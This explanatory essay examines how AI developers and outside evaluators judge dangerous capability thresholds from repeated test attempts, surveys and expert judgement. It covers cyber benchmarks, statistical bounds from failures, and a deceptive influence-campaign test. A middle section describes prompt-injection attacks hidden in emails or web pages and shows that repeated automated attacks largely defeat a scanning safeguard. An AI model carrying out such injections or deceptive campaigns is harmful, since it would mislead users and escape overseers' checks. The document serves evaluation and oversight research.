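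Sonnet 4.6 also came close to a threshold on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic set the threshold at an average of 22.5 solved tasks over ten runs, and the model averaged 21.7. Random variation between runs gives this average a standard error of up to 1.1 tasks, so the model's true average could easily be above the threshold. The threshold was meant to show that a model can "reliably" complete most tasks of this kind, but a model could average 22.5 by solving every task half the time, without reliably completing any of them.

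On the research tasks, Sonnet 4.6 crossed most of the thresholds for ruling out AI R&D-4. Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which it could not cleanly rule out that the model could replace a researcher, though it did not conclude that the model could. Anthropic had already put the required safeguards in place.

### What 30 failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 attempts. Its estimated pass@30 is zero, but its true success rate may not be. The usual 95% upper limit is the success rate at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. It is

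$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 30, the upper limit is 9.5%. A user with ten tries at that rate would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.905<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once. In general, after n failures, the upper limit on the chance of success in k further tries is 1 − 0.05<sup>k/n</sup>.

| Failures in testing | Upper limit for 1 try | For 10 tries | For 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 100.0% |
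| 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These are the highest rates that fit the evidence, and the true rate may well be zero. But a developer who wants to rule out a success has to plan for the upper limit. To keep that limit below 10%, the developer needs about 28 failed test attempts for every try an attacker could make.

Pooling several tasks gives a tighter bound only on their average success rate. If ten tasks have 30 failures each, the 300 failures together suggest that the average is probably below 1%, but the rate on one of the tasks could still be several times higher. The formula also accounts only for chance under the tested setup. If a better prompt or tool would change the success rate, more attempts with the old setup will not show that.

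Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet four challenges that required breaking into several connected computers, and it solved none with 30 attempts at each. A few months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had solved two of the four, and by February 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved all of the network challenges it was given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures may have accurately reflected its own abilities, but they were of little use for predicting what the next model could do.

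A few successes can be much more informative than the same number of failures. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on Cooling Tower, a simulated multi-step network attack. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an April version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. The three successes show that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, while any of the other models could still have a success rate of up to 26% despite its ten failures.

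### When an attacker's retries count

Top-1 accuracy can badly understate the risk from someone who can try again. Attackers usually know when they have broken into a computer, so they have the oracle that ordinary users lack. Anthropic argues that running security tests many times "better captures the behavior of a motivated attacker or defender".

Retries help less if each one is expensive or likely to alert the target, or if the attacker can't recognize a success or has to combine many steps. Anthropic notes that success in only a few of many attempts may not help a novice who needs the model to do everything alone, but could help an expert. The appropriate k therefore depends on the attacker as well as the task.

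The same reasoning applies to attacks on the model itself. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Anthropic reports the chance that at least one of k such attacks succeeds, on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks built by the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
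| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

With one attack, all three models look almost immune. With 15, Fable 5 falls victim more than six times as often as Fable 5.1.

A harder test used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Without additional safeguards, 56.87% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. A safeguard that scans incoming text for hidden instructions reduced this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38. The safeguard therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario.

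Anthropic points out that this test deliberately favors the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they plan to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the run without the safeguard, all the successful attacks were against an older Claude model that takes over when a filter blocks Fable 5.1. This matters for understanding Fable 5.1, but it matters less to users, who get both models in the same product.

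### Cybench across Claude models

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic has used different numbers of attempts and slightly different sets of challenges over time. These are the scores from its system cards:

| Model | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 of 34 (44%) | At least one success |
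| Claude Opus 4 | 22 of 39 (56%) | pass@30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 39 (56%) | pass@30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | pass@1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | pass@1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | pass@30 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score probably also allowed 30 attempts, as most of the card's other security tests did. The headline scores for Claude Sonnet models rose from 56% in May 2025 to 90% in February 2026, which understates the improvement because Sonnet 4 had 30 attempts at each challenge and the newer model had only one. With 30 attempts each, the score rose from 56% to 100%. Sonnet 4's single-attempt score could not have been higher than 56%, so pass@1 rose by at least 34 points, ignoring small differences in the set of challenges.

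A wiki page titled *Cybench* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and lists the model's pass@1 as 100%, from ten attempts at each of 35 challenges. It also lists 100% for Opus 4.6 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, up from 93% and 90% in the February card, for which Anthropic ran 37 challenges. Dropping the two hardest challenges could raise Opus 4.6's score to at most 99%, so either something else changed between the two evaluations or the wiki is wrong.

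Cybench never triggered a safety decision by itself. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and the company said in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that its risk assessment did not depend on this benchmark. Elsewhere in that card, Anthropic did tie a decision to the number of attempts. It would run harder tests if a model solved medium-difficulty challenges in three categories with 30 attempts each. The model had little success on the medium-difficulty challenges, so the company skipped the harder tests.

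By February 2026, Anthropic considered Cybench saturated and said its existing tests could no longer track progress in cyber capabilities. Its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists four cyber evaluations but not Cybench.

Other security benchmarks use other values of k. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 of them into an index. Most report pass@1, but one from Anthropic uses pass@8 and a set of simulated attacks from OpenAI uses pass@16. For its capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI makes 16 attempts and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means picking the best 12 of the 16 attempts, the result is pass@16, because the best 12 include a success whenever any attempt succeeded. For a challenge with a 5% chance of success per attempt, pass@12 is 46% and pass@16 is 56%.

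### The survey that replaced the tests

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous research were saturated, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

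The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question.

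METR's strongest objection is that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely", covered any probability below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%. A 49% chance would be far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees read in its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it received only summaries. METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, given the results of its earlier experiments with software developers.

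Anthropic had used a smaller survey for Claude Opus 4, in which all four researchers said that the model could not fully automate a junior researcher's job. If they had been a random sample of the staff, their unanimous answer would still be consistent with up to 53% of the staff disagreeing.

METR also questioned what the survey was meant to rule out. A model that ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the research direction would not fully automate research, but it could still greatly speed up AI development and create many of the same risks.

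Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it became available only after release, so a developer can't use that part to decide whether to release a model.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though METR says the company removed nothing.

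### A score in the threshold range

Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is an example of a model scoring high enough to reach a threshold. Anthropic's rules on harmful manipulation have two tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

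The test puts a model in charge of a simulated social media campaign lasting several weeks, with obstacles such as account bans. The two scenarios are about discouraging people from voting and inflaming social divisions. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at the hardest level and took the median score out of 32. It used "helpful-only" versions of the models, with less of the training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

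| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored near the test's maximum, so the test no longer clearly separated levels of ability around the threshold. The targets were also simulated by Claude, so the test could not show whether real people would trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

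The point about simulated people is persuasive, because the definition of Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people. The argument from saturation is weaker, because a near-perfect score is still evidence that a model has reached a threshold below the test's maximum. A saturated test can't rule out greater abilities, since it doesn't measure ability above that maximum. Saturation undermines a high score only if the test is too easy to represent the threshold, and such a test was never suitable for confirming Tier 2.

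A test can never trigger a safeguard if low scores count as reassurance and high scores count as inconclusive. However, Anthropic did not treat the result as a clean pass. It is strengthening its safeguards and building a more realistic test. The released version of the model, with its full safety training, refused to take part in either scenario. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same test.

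### Judgement in place of scores

Anthropic gives several reasons for relying on expert judgement. Its models now score high on many of the tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities. It also says parts of its thresholds involve "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" or need better measurement. And once safeguards are in place, the decision may no longer depend on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

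For Claude Opus 4.8, specialists first reviewed automated tests, trials with people and outside assessments. Other staff then commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The same system card explains a change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with some expertise create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Under the new wording, it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

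The company calls this a clarification and says its earlier conclusions would have been the same. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, but it is harder to express as a benchmark score and leaves more room for interpretation. A threshold whose wording can change from one model to the next provides less assurance than a fixed one, even if each change is reasonable.

Judgement can take account of evidence that is lost in an average score. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached this threshold partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If every dangerous project requires a certain skill, a consistent failure at that skill is more informative than a high average on everything else. This argument depends on the weakness persisting even with better tools or human help.

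Outside evaluators face the same shortage of hard tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

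Such an assessment can catch faulty reasoning, but it checks the underlying evidence less well than independent testing does. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that its models can be released. The dispute continued with the next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed Anthropic's judgement on automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

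Some of the evidence behind these judgements can be measured without a benchmark. In the Opus 5.5 assessment, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. The pace of development is closer to the concern than a test score is, and it can't saturate in the same way. But it lags, because a sustained doubling shows up only after the models responsible have been in use for some time. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended also tracking earlier signs, such as gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms and changes in research spending.
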